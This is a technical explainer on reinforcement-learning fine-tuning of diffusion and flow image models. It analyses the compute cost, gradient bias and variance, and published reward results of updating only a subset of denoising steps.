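# Updating only some denoising steps when fine-tuning diffusion models on a reward

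## How does a diffusion model learn from a reward given only to the finished image?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image or video by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Developers first train the model to imitate a large collection of pictures. They usually want it to make pictures that people like or that match the prompt, so many add a second stage of training. A scoring program rates finished images, and reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. The standard method trains the model at every denoising step, but many recent methods train it at only some steps, mainly to save computation. Whether skipping steps is sensible depends on how the score for the finished image is used to train each step.

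### From noise to image in T steps

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) describes two chains that run in opposite directions. The forward chain, which involves no learning, gradually mixes Gaussian noise into a real image $x_0$ until only noise remains. The reverse chain starts from pure noise $x_T$, and at each step a network estimates a slightly cleaner version from the current noisy one. Each such call of the sampler is a denoising step, and a sample takes $T$ of them. Stable Diffusion and similar models do this on a compressed representation of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

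Flow matching, the method behind newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, describes the same journey with simpler geometry. It draws a straight line between an image $x_0$ and a noise sample $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, $\epsilon - x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted velocity $v_\theta$ to a lower noise level $s$:

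$$x_s = x_t + (s-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t).$$

The model denoises in a chain of steps because a single jump from $t=1$ to $t=0$ would generally give a poor image. Many different images could have produced the same noisy latent, and the network can only predict an average over them. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, once the latents are suitably rescaled, diffusion and flow models follow the same update rule, in which the new latent is the old latent plus the network's output times the change in noise level. An argument about which steps to train therefore applies to both kinds of model.

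Papers differ in how they number the denoising steps. In most, $x_T$ or $x_1$ is the noise and the count runs down to the image at $x_0$, but *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), puts the noise at $x_0$ and counts up. The words "early" and "late" avoid this ambiguity. Early steps come first in sampling, when noise is high, and settle the overall layout of the image, while late steps come last, when noise is low, and refine its details.

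### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever led to a good result, which requires computing that probability. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image given its prompt, $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, is intractable because it would require a sum over every sequence of intermediate images that could have led to that image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the difficulty by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Most work on training selected steps builds on their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). At each step, the state consists of the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current latent $x_t$. The action is the next latent, $x_{t-1}$, which becomes part of the next state. The reward is zero until the image is complete,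 when the scoring program returns $r(x_0, c)$.

This helps because the probability of one step is easy to compute. A standard diffusion sampler draws the next latent from a Gaussian whose mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ comes from the network and whose variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed in advance. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the step probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the expected reward is a sum too:

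$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

At each step, the sampler produces $x_{t-1}$ by adding random noise, $\sigma_t \epsilon$, to the network's mean. If the finished image scores well, the gradient moves the mean at that step towards $x_{t-1}$; if the score is negative, the gradient moves it away. A step with no randomness would provide no learning signal, because $x_{t-1}$ would equal the mean.

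The formula never differentiates the reward, so any program that returns a number can serve as one. One of the first rewards Black and colleagues tried was the size of the image as a JPEG file. They ran 50-step chains on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and accumulated the gradient over all 50 steps for each image. DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on file size, which was minimized in one task and maximized in another, and on predicted aesthetic quality. Reward-weighted regression is an older approach that trains on the model's own finished samples, weighted by score, and does not use the chain of steps that produced them.

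Later work mostly uses learned scores. HPS-v2.1, PickScore and ImageReward estimate which images people would prefer for a given prompt. HPS-v2.1 is a version of the scorer in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which is based on 798,090 human choices between images. PickScore is based on the choices of app users in *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), and *ImageReward* (2023) is based on 136,892 comparisons by annotators who also rated prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness. CLIP score measures only how closely an image's content matches its prompt, using a network that compares images with text.

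### The probability ratio and clipping

The gradient above is valid only for samples from the current model. Once the weights have moved, the old samples are out of date, and new ones are expensive. Black and colleagues wanted several updates from each batch, so they multiplied each step's term by a probability ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)},$$

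where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the weights that generated the sample. Before the first update the ratio is exactly 1. If an update makes the recorded latent more probable the ratio climbs above 1, and if it makes it less probable the ratio falls below.

The correction becomes unreliable when the new model has drifted far from the old one, and clipping limits the drift. The training objective for one step is

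$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where $A$, the advantage, is a centred and rescaled version of the reward. Suppose $A$ is positive. Training gains by raising $\rho_t$ until it reaches $1+\varepsilon$, after which the objective is flat and that step's term contributes no gradient. For negative $A$ the same thing happens at $1-\varepsilon$. The test applies to each step separately, so one step of an image can hit its limit while the others go on learning. Black and colleagues found that they needed a very small clip range by the standards of reinforcement learning, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and DanceGRPO later used the same value. In their main variant they drew 256 images at a time and made four updates from them, which did slightly better than a single update without the ratio.

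### Scoring images against their siblings

If every image scores between 0.2 and 0.4, the plain gradient encourages all of them, even the worst, because every reward is positive. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards fixes this. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, note that any baseline that does not depend on the sample itself leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce its variance. Black and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt.

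Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models, takes its baseline from the current batch. The model generates a group of images from one prompt, and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four images have rewards of 0.21, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.35. The mean is 0.28. The squared deviations average 0.0025, so the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more probable and those that produced the first two less probable, with the best and worst images influencing the update most. Adding 0.1 to all four rewards would change nothing, because the advantages depend only on how the rewards compare within the group. Groups are larger in practice. DanceGRPO uses 12 images per prompt, and *Flow-GRPO*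 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which brought GRPO to flow models, uses 24.

Each image has only one advantage but $T$ denoising steps, and both methods assign that advantage to every step. If the best of the four images took ten steps, all ten receive 1.4.

This is less careless than it sounds. The only reward arrives after the last step, so the reward that follows any one decision really is the same final score, and the policy gradient formula prescribes exactly this sharing. The trouble is noise. Imagine that the best image owes its score to a good layout, which an early step settled, and that a late step left a smudge in one corner. The update makes the layout more probable, and it makes the smudge more probable as well. Over many samples the error washes out, because smudges turn up in low-scoring images too, but washing it out takes a lot of samples. Liu, He and Li count this among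 the core weaknesses of the original method, on the grounds that early and late steps contribute very different things to an image and yet get the same signal. (The same advantage does not mean a gradient of the same size. The other factor in each term, the gradient of the log-probability, varies with the noise level and with how sensitive the network is at that step.)

### Why flow models need added noise

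Everything so far assumes that each step involves a random draw, as it does in the diffusion samplers used in the DDPO experiments. Flow models normally update the image with a discretised ordinary differential equation (ODE) instead, which has no random term, so the starting noise completely determines the final image.

Deterministic sampling causes two problems, which Liu and colleagues explain in the Flow-GRPO paper. The ratio $\rho_t$ requires the probability of the next latent, which takes a lot of computation under deterministic dynamics, and the only exploration comes from the choice of starting noise. The second problem is especially clear in DanceGRPO, which starts all the images in a group from the same noise; in its video experiments, different starting noise led to unstable training and reward exploitation. Under ODE sampling, the images in such a group would be identical and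 receive identical rewards, leaving no advantage to learn from. Different starting noise would make the rewards differ, but no denoising step would involve a random choice that could explain the differences.

The remedy is to replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at every step. Adding noise alone would spoil the image, since the latents would be noisier than the network expects at each level. The SDE therefore includes a correction that removes a matching amount. For a step of size $h$ towards lower noise, the update reads

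$$x_{t-h} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t \sqrt{h}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

$$\mu_\theta(x_t, t) = x_t - h\left[v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr)\right].$$

With $\sigma_t = 0$ this is the deterministic update again. With $\sigma_t > 0$ the next latent has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2 h$, and its log-probability is a squared distance:

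$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-h} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-h} - \mu_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2 h} + \text{const}.$$

That is all the DDPO gradient needs. In the limit of very small steps, the SDE's latents have the same distribution at each noise level as the ODE's. In practice, the distributions are close if there are enough steps. In Flow-GRPO's comparison, 40-step ODE and 40-step SDE samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium looked alike, while 10-step SDE samples showed colour drift and blurred detail. The added noise is only for training, and developers can use the ODE to sample from the finished model.

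Flow-GRPO sets the amount of added noise with $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and chooses $a = 0.7$, which puts far more randomness into the early steps. With equal steps of 0.1, the standard deviation of the added noise is about 0.66 at $t=0.9$, 0.22 at $t=0.5$ and 0.07 at $t=0.1$. Liu and colleagues varied $a$ on a task that rewards legible text in images. A value of 0.1 slowed learning, and values between 0.7 and 1.0 did about equally well. Much larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

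The method works well with a suitable amount of noise. Flow-GRPO raised the same model's accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks the number, colour and position of objects in an image, from 63% to 95% while training on every step of every rollout. For one prompt, a group of 24 images with ten steps each gives 240 terms in the gradient, but these terms share only 24 rewards. DanceGRPO, published in the same month, already leaves out some of the terms to save computation. This raises the question of whether training must update all $T$ steps that share a reward.

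## What does skipping steps save, and what does it do to the gradient?

A trainer can skip steps because it stores every latent during the rollout and does not generate the image again for the update. The ratio $\rho_t$ for one step depends only on the current network and what the trainer stored for that step, so the trainer can compute it for all $T$ steps or for only four, in any order. Each skipped step saves a forward and a backward pass through the network and removes one term from the gradient.

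### Three changes that share a description

"Training on fewer steps" can mean three different things, and they differ in what happens during the rollout.

Xue and colleagues keep the full rollout, with noise added at all $T$ steps. After the images are finished and scored, the trainer picks a subset of steps for each image and computes the loss only there, normally leaving out a random 40%. We can call this "subset updating". The noise at the omitted steps still helped make the image and affected its reward, but the model doesn't learn from it directly.

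A noise window also changes the rollout, because the sampler adds noise only at the steps the trainer will update and denoises deterministically everywhere else. *MixGRPO* (2025), a paper from Tencent and Peking University, uses a window of four consecutive steps out of 25 and moves it during training. Flow-GRPO-Fast, which Liu and colleagues later added to their Flow-GRPO code, adds noise at only one or two steps. The trainer could not update the remaining steps even if there were time to do so. According to verl-omni's *Mix-GRPO* (2026), the documentation for one implementation of MixGRPO, only the steps inside the window have meaningful log-probabilities.

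The third change is to shorten the whole chain during training, which Liu and colleagues call denoising reduction. Flow-GRPO trains on ten-step rollouts and updates all ten steps, so the gradient is complete for a ten-step sampler. The open question is whether what the model learns carries over to the longer chain that developers use afterwards.

| Practice | Example | Rollout steps | Steps with noise | Updated steps |
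|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset updating | DanceGRPO, as run for *MixGRPO* | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| Noise window | *MixGRPO* | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Shorter rollout | Flow-GRPO | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These changes are easy to mix up. The abstract of *MixGRPO* groups Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO together as methods that have to optimise over all denoising steps, although DanceGRPO already skips many of them. Some methods also combine two of the changes. MixGRPO-Flash, for example, uses a noise window, then switches to a faster ODE solver that takes fewer, larger steps after the window.

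### The rollout puts a floor under the cost

Only a finished image has a reward, so subset updating and a noise window both still require a complete rollout. Updating fewer steps reduces only the network evaluations used for updates, so it makes sense to count these separately from the evaluations used for rollouts.

*MixGRPO* reports timings for FLUX.1 Dev with 12 images per prompt on 32 GPUs. With 25-step rollouts, one DanceGRPO iteration took 291.3 seconds when the trainer updated 14 steps and 150.0 seconds when it updated four, so updating 71% fewer steps cut the time by 49%. The four-step run also reached lower rewards.

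The simplest model of the cost is a fixed amount $F$ for the rollout and everything else that happens once, plus an amount $c$ for each of the $K$ updated steps:

$$\text{time}(K) = F + cK.$$

The two timings give

$$c = \frac{291.3 - 150.0}{14 - 4} \approx 14.1 \text{ s}, \qquad F = 150.0 - 4 \times 14.1 \approx 93.5 \text{ s}.$$

On this line, updating all 25 steps would take about 447 seconds an iteration, and updating a single step about 108. Both numbers are extrapolated from two points, and a straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that iteration time grows linearly with the number of steps updated.

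If the line is accurate, cutting the number of updated steps from 25 to four would make training three times as fast. Cutting it from four to one would reduce the remaining time by only 28%, because the rollout already takes up most of that time. The rollout accounts for about 21% of the time at 25 updated steps, 62% at four and 87% at one. Even a trainer that updated no steps would be only 4.8 times as fast as one that updated all 25.

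Other timings in the same paper allow a rough check on $F$. Sampling one image in 25 steps took 9.3 seconds. Training used 9,600 prompts over 300 iterations, or 32 prompts an iteration, which suggests that each GPU handled one prompt and all 12 of its images. Sampling 12 images would take 112 seconds, already more than the fitted 93.5 seconds, which should include scoring the images too. $F$ can also be estimated by comparing two runs that each updated four steps. MixGRPO took 150.8 seconds an iteration with 25 rollout steps, and MixGRPO-Flash took 83.3 seconds with eight. The difference is about 4.0 seconds per rollout step, or 99 seconds for 25. So $F$ is probably between 90 and 115 seconds. If $F$ is really 112, the 14-step timing implies 12.8 seconds per updated step, and updating all 25 would take 432 seconds instead of 447, so the general picture holds but the estimates aren't accurate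 to three digits.

An updated step therefore takes about three and a half times as long as a rollout step. This is roughly as expected, since a rollout step is one forward pass and an updated step adds a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Many trainers also repeat part of the forward pass to save memory, which adds more time. Adding the network evaluations from both kinds of step together hides this difference. Going from 14 updated steps to four cuts the total number of evaluations by 26%, from 39 to 29, but cuts the measured time by 49%.

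Training time barely depends on which steps the trainer updates or whether the other steps have noise. DanceGRPO took 150.0 seconds with its usual choice of four steps and 150.1 with the first four, and MixGRPO's four-step window took 150.8. If a noise window gives a higher reward than subset updating at the same $K$, it does so in almost the same time.

A window can reduce the computation in a rollout in one way. Images that start from the same noise stay identical until the window begins, so the steps before it can be computed once and shared. Flow-GRPO-Fast, by Liu and colleagues, denoises once per prompt up to a randomly chosen step, adds noise there to split the path into a group of images, and finishes each image separately. With 24 images, ten steps and a split after the fifth, the shared part takes 5 network evaluations and the separate parts take $24 \times 5 = 120$, for a total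 of 125 instead of the 240 needed by ordinary sampling. Later splits save more, and adding the noise at the first step saves nothing. The algorithm in *MixGRPO* also starts every image in a group from the same noise, but as written it denoises each one from the beginning, so it repeats identical work once the window has moved past the first step.

### Memory stays about the same

Backpropagation needs the network's intermediate activations, which take up far more memory than the latents. Policy-gradient trainers need to hold these activations for only one step at a time. The stored latents are constants, so no gradient flows from one step to the next, and the gradient of the sum over steps is the sum of the separate gradients. The trainer can run one step forwards and backwards, add the gradient to a running total, discard the activations and go on to the next step. It would need much more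 memory for 25 steps than for four if it kept all the activations until a single backward pass at the end.

The DDPO trainer in TRL, a reinforcement-learning library from Hugging Face (2023), loops over the chosen steps and calls the backward pass inside the loop. Peak memory therefore depends on the size of the network and how many images it processes together, but hardly at all on $K$. The trainer also stores the latents for every step, including steps it skips during training, but for Stable Diffusion v1 these take up a few megabytes per image.

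Black (2023) reports that *ddpo-pytorch*, the public PyTorch version of DDPO by the method's first author, can fine-tune Stable Diffusion in less than 10 GB of memory with low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation saves memory because the optimiser tracks far fewer numbers. Skipping steps saves no comparable amount in a trainer that already handles them one at a time, so a developer who runs out of memory will need another way to reduce memory use.

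Methods that differentiate the reward itself and send the gradient back through the sampler do link the denoising steps, and backpropagating through more of the chain means storing more of it.

### The timestep fraction in DDPO code

Subset updating predates DanceGRPO. Hugging Face's *Reinforcement learning training with DDPO* directs users to the trainer in TRL, which has a setting called `train_timestep_fraction`. With 50-step sampling, the trainer updates all 50 steps at the default of 1.0 and ten of them at 0.2.

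In the code, the trainer scores the images, shuffles the order of the steps separately for each image, and then trains on the first $K$. Each image therefore gets its own uniformly random set of steps, with no repeats. If the trainer reuses the images for another pass, it shuffles again and draws a new set.

A run can train on fewer denoising steps and still update the weights just as often. Hugging Face's TRL accumulates gradients over many images and steps before each weight update, and it sets the accumulation length to a chosen number of image batches multiplied by $K$. A run that generates 256 images and updates the weights after every 64 therefore makes four updates whether it trains on 50 steps per image or ten. With ten, each update uses 640 terms instead of 3,200. Black's formula for *ddpo-pytorch* also leaves out the number of denoising steps. It calculates the training steps per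 round by dividing the images generated by the effective training batch, then multiplying by the number of passes over the images.

In the pseudocode for DanceGRPO, however, the weight update is inside the loop over steps. Read literally, this means the weights change once per step, so a trainer that skipped 40% of the steps would make 40% fewer weight updates. The pseudocode for MixGRPO has the same form, but the text of *MixGRPO* describes accumulating gradients over three of the 12 images at a time and making four weight updates per iteration, so the number of updates again depends on the number of images, not the window size. Anyone comparing two values of $K$ should check whether the code updates the weights after each step or after each batch of images. If it updates after each step, changing $K$ also changes the number of weight updates, which could account for a difference in the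 results.

### Random subsets estimate the full gradient

Write $g_t$ for the term that step $t$ of one image contributes to the gradient, so that the full gradient for that image is $G = g_1 + \dots + g_T$. Choose $K$ of the steps uniformly at random, add up their terms and multiply by $T/K$:

$$\hat G = \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in S} g_t.$$

Each step belongs to the chosen set $S$ with probability $K/T$. For a given rollout, the average of $\hat G$ over all possible choices is therefore

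$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G] = \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{K}{T}\,g_t = G.$$

The estimate is unbiased: it is wrong for almost any particular choice, but its errors average to zero.

Suppose four steps contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the gradient, for a total of 10. Doubling the sum of each of the six possible pairs gives 14, 12, 10, 10, 8 and 6, which average 10. A trainer that always chose the first two steps would get 14, however many images it used. A single rescaling factor can't correct this in general, because the actual $g_t$ are vectors, and the sum of the first two may point in a different direction from the sum of all four.

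The argument also holds when steps have unequal chances of being chosen. If step $t$ is chosen with known probability $\pi_t$, dividing its term by $\pi_t$ makes the total unbiased, provided that every $\pi_t$ is greater than zero. A fixed subset fails this condition because some steps are never chosen. A randomly placed window meets it but gives steps unequal chances. For example, a window of four consecutive steps out of 25 can start in 22 places. A step in the middle falls inside four of these windows, while the first and last steps fall inside one each. Without a correction, the first and last steps have a quarter of the influence they should have relative to the middle steps.

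A sliding window updates a fixed subset of steps at any given moment, so updates are balanced over the whole run only if the window crosses the entire denoising chain. verl-omni describes the sliding schedule as exercising every part of the chain over the course of training, which assumes a long enough run. In *MixGRPO*, the window starts at the noisiest steps and moves forward one step every 25 iterations, for at most 300 iterations. At that rate it reaches only the 15th of 25 steps, and the last ten never supply a gradient.

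Even with equal probabilities, the proof above does not cover noise windows. It assumes a rollout with noise at every step, only part of which the trainer uses. With a window, the rollout itself depends on the window's position, because the steps after it add no noise. Averaging over window positions therefore gives the gradient of a different objective, in which the place where the model is random varies between rollouts. This may well be a good objective, but the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased for the original one.

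The factor $T/K$ rarely appears in the code because most objectives are averages, and an average over $K$ random steps is already an unbiased estimate of the average over all $T$. Xue and colleagues write their objective as an average over all $T$ steps, and *MixGRPO* averages over the steps in the window. TRL has no explicit factor either. The library it uses for gradient accumulation divides each loss by the accumulation length, which includes $K$, so the result is also an average.

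TRL and MixGRPO both use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so leaving out a constant factor that multiplies every gradient would change very little. Extra noise, however, increases the typical size without adding to the useful part of the gradient, so AdamW takes smaller steps in the useful direction.

### A skipped step still changes

Denoising steps that are skipped during fine-tuning still change, because one network handles all the steps. It takes the noise level as an input, and a change to its weights affects its output at every noise level. If step 20 is left out, it contributes nothing to the weight update, but the network's output at that step still changes.

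The first-order effect is easy to write down. Let $\bar g_t$ be the expected gradient term for step $t$, and suppose the trainer moves the weights by a small amount $\eta h$, where $h$ is the sum of $\bar g_t$ over the updated steps only. The expected reward then changes by approximately

$$\eta\, h \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar g_t = \eta\,\lVert h\rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{t\ \text{skipped}} h \cdot \bar g_t.$$

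The first part is the gain from the updated steps, which is never negative. The second is the side effect on the skipped steps. If their gradients point in much the same direction as $h$, the update improves those steps too, without the compute needed to train on them. If they point the other way, the update makes those steps worse, and nothing in training corrects this.

*MixGRPO* argues that the gradients of early and late steps conflict, so it is more efficient to train on one part of the chain at a time. The gradients may conflict, but updating only a few steps does not remove the conflict, because all the steps share the same weights. The weights change to suit the updated steps, even where this makes the skipped steps worse. That is worthwhile if the reward depends mainly on the updated steps, but not otherwise. Choosing the steps at random avoids the problem on average, because every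 step is sometimes chosen and the expected update is the full gradient.

### How many steps should a fixed budget update?

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, so a trainer must choose how best to use a fixed amount of computing time. They can make many rollouts and update a few steps of each, or make fewer rollouts and update more steps of each. Survey designers face the same choice when they decide how many towns to visit and how many households to interview in each. The following derivation applies their theory of two-stage sampling to denoising steps. It is a new calculation, not a published result about diffusion models.

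Let $c_r$ be the cost of one rollout and $c_t$ the cost of one updated step. A budget $C$ then pays for $n = C/(c_r + K c_t)$ rollouts. Let $S_b^2$ be the variance between rollouts of the average step gradient, and let $S_w^2$ be the variance of the step gradients within a rollout, computed with divisor $T-1$ and averaged over rollouts. (For vectors, these are sums over all the weights.) If the trainer draws $K$ steps uniformly without repeats, the variance of its overall average is

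$$V(K) = \frac{1}{n}\left[S_b^2 + \left(\frac{1}{K}-\frac{1}{T}\right)S_w^2\right].$$

The first term comes from having only $n$ rollouts. The second comes from looking at $K$ steps when there are $T$, and it disappears when $K = T$. Substituting for $n$ and collecting terms gives

$$V(K) = \frac{c_r + K c_t}{C}\left[\left(S_b^2 - \frac{S_w^2}{T}\right) + \frac{S_w^2}{K}\right].$$

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on $K$. One grows in proportion to $K$, the other shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and $V$ is smallest where they are equal:

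$$K^{*2} = \frac{S_w^2\, c_r}{\left(S_b^2 - S_w^2/T\right) c_t}.$$

$K^*$ increases with the compute needed per rollout, because it becomes worth updating more steps of each one, and decreases with the compute needed per update. If the formula gives more than $T$, or if the bracket in the denominator is zero or negative, the best choice is to update every step.

The bracket has a simple meaning. Suppose that all step gradients have the same mean and the same variance $s^2$, and that any two from the same rollout have correlation $\rho$. Then $S_w^2 = (1-\rho)s^2$ and the bracket is exactly $\rho s^2$, so

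$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_r}{c_t}}.$$

If the steps of one rollout largely repeat each other's information, training on a few of them is enough. But if each step adds new information, skipping some wastes part of a rollout that the trainer has already generated.

In the DanceGRPO timings, $c_r/c_t$ is about $93.5/14.1 = 6.6$. With that ratio, the formula gives an optimum of four updated steps when $\rho$ is about 0.3, 14 when it is about 0.03, and all 25 when it is below about 0.01. Using 112 seconds for the rollout would raise $K^*$ by about 15%. The table shows how long each choice would take to reach a given gradient accuracy, compared with updating all 25 steps. The iteration times for 25 steps and one step are extrapolated.

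| Updated steps | Seconds per iteration | Relative time, $\rho = 0$ | Relative time, $\rho = 0.1$ | Relative time, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 447 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 291 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 150 | 2.10 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 108 | 6.02 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

We have good reason to expect $\rho$ to be small. In a rollout with noise at every step, the gradient of each step's log-probability is proportional to the fresh noise drawn at that step. This noise is independent across steps and has mean zero regardless of what happened before, so the log-probability gradients of two different steps are exactly uncorrelated under the model that generated the sample. The shared advantage could introduce correlation, because it multiplies the gradient at every step of an image and depends on all the steps. But it is a single number, and it mostly scales or reverses all of an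 image's step gradients together, which leaves orthogonal gradients orthogonal. Some correlation may remain, and its size in a real model has to be measured.

If $\rho$ is close to zero, updating only a few steps looks hard to justify. Reaching the same accuracy would take about twice as long when updating four steps as when updating all 25, even though each iteration is three times faster. If the steps can have different average gradients, the bracket is even smaller, which strengthens this conclusion.

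The derivation assumes that rollouts are independent, although GRPO compares the images in a group with each other. It also assumes that the weights stay fixed while the trainer collects gradients, and that compute is linear in $K$. It covers only steps chosen uniformly at random, and compares methods by the variance of their gradients rather than by their final reward.

Any real advantage of updating a few random steps must come from something these assumptions leave out, possibly the pace of training. A trainer that updates four steps per iteration completes about three iterations in the time it takes to complete one that updates all 25. If each iteration includes the same number of weight updates, the weights change about three times as often, using fresher samples. With an optimiser like AdamW, whose updates depend little on the size of the gradient, this can speed up early progress even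 when each gradient is worse. A developer could get some of the same benefit while updating every step by using smaller batches or a higher learning rate, so a fair comparison would tune those settings separately for each $K$.

The other possibilities involve giving up uniform sampling of steps or a rollout with noise at every step. If some steps add a lot of variance to the gradient and improve the model very little, a trainer may do better by always skipping them and accepting the bias. If the sampler adds noise only at the updated steps, the skipped steps no longer add to the spread of rewards within a group of images. This changes the variance of every $g_t$ as well as the number of terms in the sum.

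## How much of the reward gain survives when a random subset of steps is updated?

Updating a random 60% of the denoising steps keeps most of the reward gain, while updating four of 25 steps loses much of it. The evidence comes from three sets of experiments, each by a different team.

### DanceGRPO's five conditions

Xue and colleagues ran the first test on HunyuanVideo-T2I, a video model reduced to a single latent frame so that it produces still images. They trained this model on HPS-v2.1, and in their main run the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.33. For the ablation they trained it in five ways, updating:

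- the first 30% of steps, starting from noise
- a random 30%
- the last 40%
- a random 60%
- all steps

With 25-step rollouts, and rounding up as their pseudocode does, these come to 8, 8, 10, 15 and 25 updated steps.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the first 30% of steps contribute far more than their share to the result, but that training on those steps alone does worse than training on the whole chain, probably because the model gets too little training on late refinement. As a compromise, DanceGRPO leaves out a random 40% of steps by default. Elsewhere they say that some steps can be omitted "without compromising performance", citing this ablation.

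That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The results appear only as reward curves smoothed with a moving average, with no final scores or mention of random seeds. We therefore can't tell what percentage of the gain each condition kept, or whether a second run would put the curves in the same order. The written discussion never directly compares the random 60% run with the full run, even though the default depends on that comparison.

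The first 30% and the random 30% contain the same number of steps, so comparing them isolates the effect of position. Comparing the random 30%, the random 60% and the full chain isolates the effect of the number of steps. The early and late subsets differ in both, since the late one has two more steps. The extra steps should favour the late subset, so they don't undermine the conclusion that early steps matter more, but they make it hard to tell how much more.

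Xue and colleagues say they always use the 40% dropout, so their main results are evidence that random subsets can work. Training on HPS-v2.1 raised Stable Diffusion v1.4's score on that reward from 0.239 to 0.365, and FLUX's from 0.304 to 0.372. These gains are large, but without matching runs that update every step, we can't tell whether the dropout reduced them.

### Comparing 60% of the steps with all of them

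Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BranchGRPO*, ran DanceGRPO on FLUX as a baseline for their own method, once with all 20 steps updated and once with a random 12. They trained for 300 iterations on 16 GPUs and scored the results on four measures, the last of which, Unified Reward, is a learned scorer that concentrates on semantics. (Their list of settings gives 16 sampling steps, not 20, but the updated share is 60% either way.)

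The table also includes the DanceGRPO runs on FLUX from *MixGRPO*. The 14-step run follows the official DanceGRPO setting and updates one step fewer than 60% of the 25 steps.

| Source | Updated steps | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None (base model) | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.112 | 3.370 |
| Li and colleagues | All 20 | 0.360 | 0.234 | 1.612 | 3.388 |
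| Li and colleagues | Random 12 of 20 | 0.353 | 0.228 | 1.517 | 3.362 |
| *MixGRPO* | None (base model) | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.088 | 3.370 |
| *MixGRPO* | Random 14 of 25 | 0.356 | 0.233 | 1.436 | 3.397 |
| *MixGRPO* | Random 4 of 25 | 0.334 | 0.225 | 1.335 | 3.374 |
| *MixGRPO* | First 4 of 25 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 1.235 | 3.325 |

A raw score is hard to judge without knowing where the model started, so it helps to calculate what share of the gain survives:

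$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{score with fewer steps} - \text{base score}}{\text{score with more steps} - \text{base score}}.$$

For 12 steps against 20 on HPS-v2.1, this is $0.040/0.047$, or 85%.

| Comparison | HPS-v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Unified Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 12 of 20, against all 20 | 85% | 14% | 81% | Below base |
| Random 4 of 25, against random 14 | 49% | Below base | 71% | 15% |
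| First 4 of 25, against random 14 | 47% | 33% | 42% | Below base |

In Li and colleagues' runs, dropping 40% of the steps gave worse results on every measure. On the two measures that training moved most, it lost 15% to 19% of the gain. They also describe the run that updated 60% of the steps as markedly unstable, while the run with all steps converged more smoothly. These results qualify the claim from Xue and colleagues only slightly, because a developer who drops 40% of the steps can still expect most of the improvement in HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward.

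Another result from Li and colleagues points the opposite way. Their own method generates images in a branching tree and gives each step its own advantage. In one variant, they left the rollout unchanged but skipped the gradient at a block of four consecutive steps, moving the block one step later every 30 iterations. This cut updated evaluations per image by 37%, from 13.7 to 8.6, and all four scores rose, with HPS-v2.1 going from 0.363 to 0.369. They interpret this as evidence that late steps are largely redundant. The skipped steps were not random, so the result provides little evidence about DanceGRPO's dropout, but it shows that leaving out over a third of the updates need not reduce the reward.

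### Cutting to four steps

*MixGRPO* tests a much smaller subset. Its reruns trained on all four scorers at once, weighted equally. Going from 14 random steps to four roughly halved the iteration time but removed half of the HPS-v2.1 gain and 29% of the ImageReward gain. PickScore ended at 0.225, slightly below the untrained model's 0.227, even though it was one of the training rewards.

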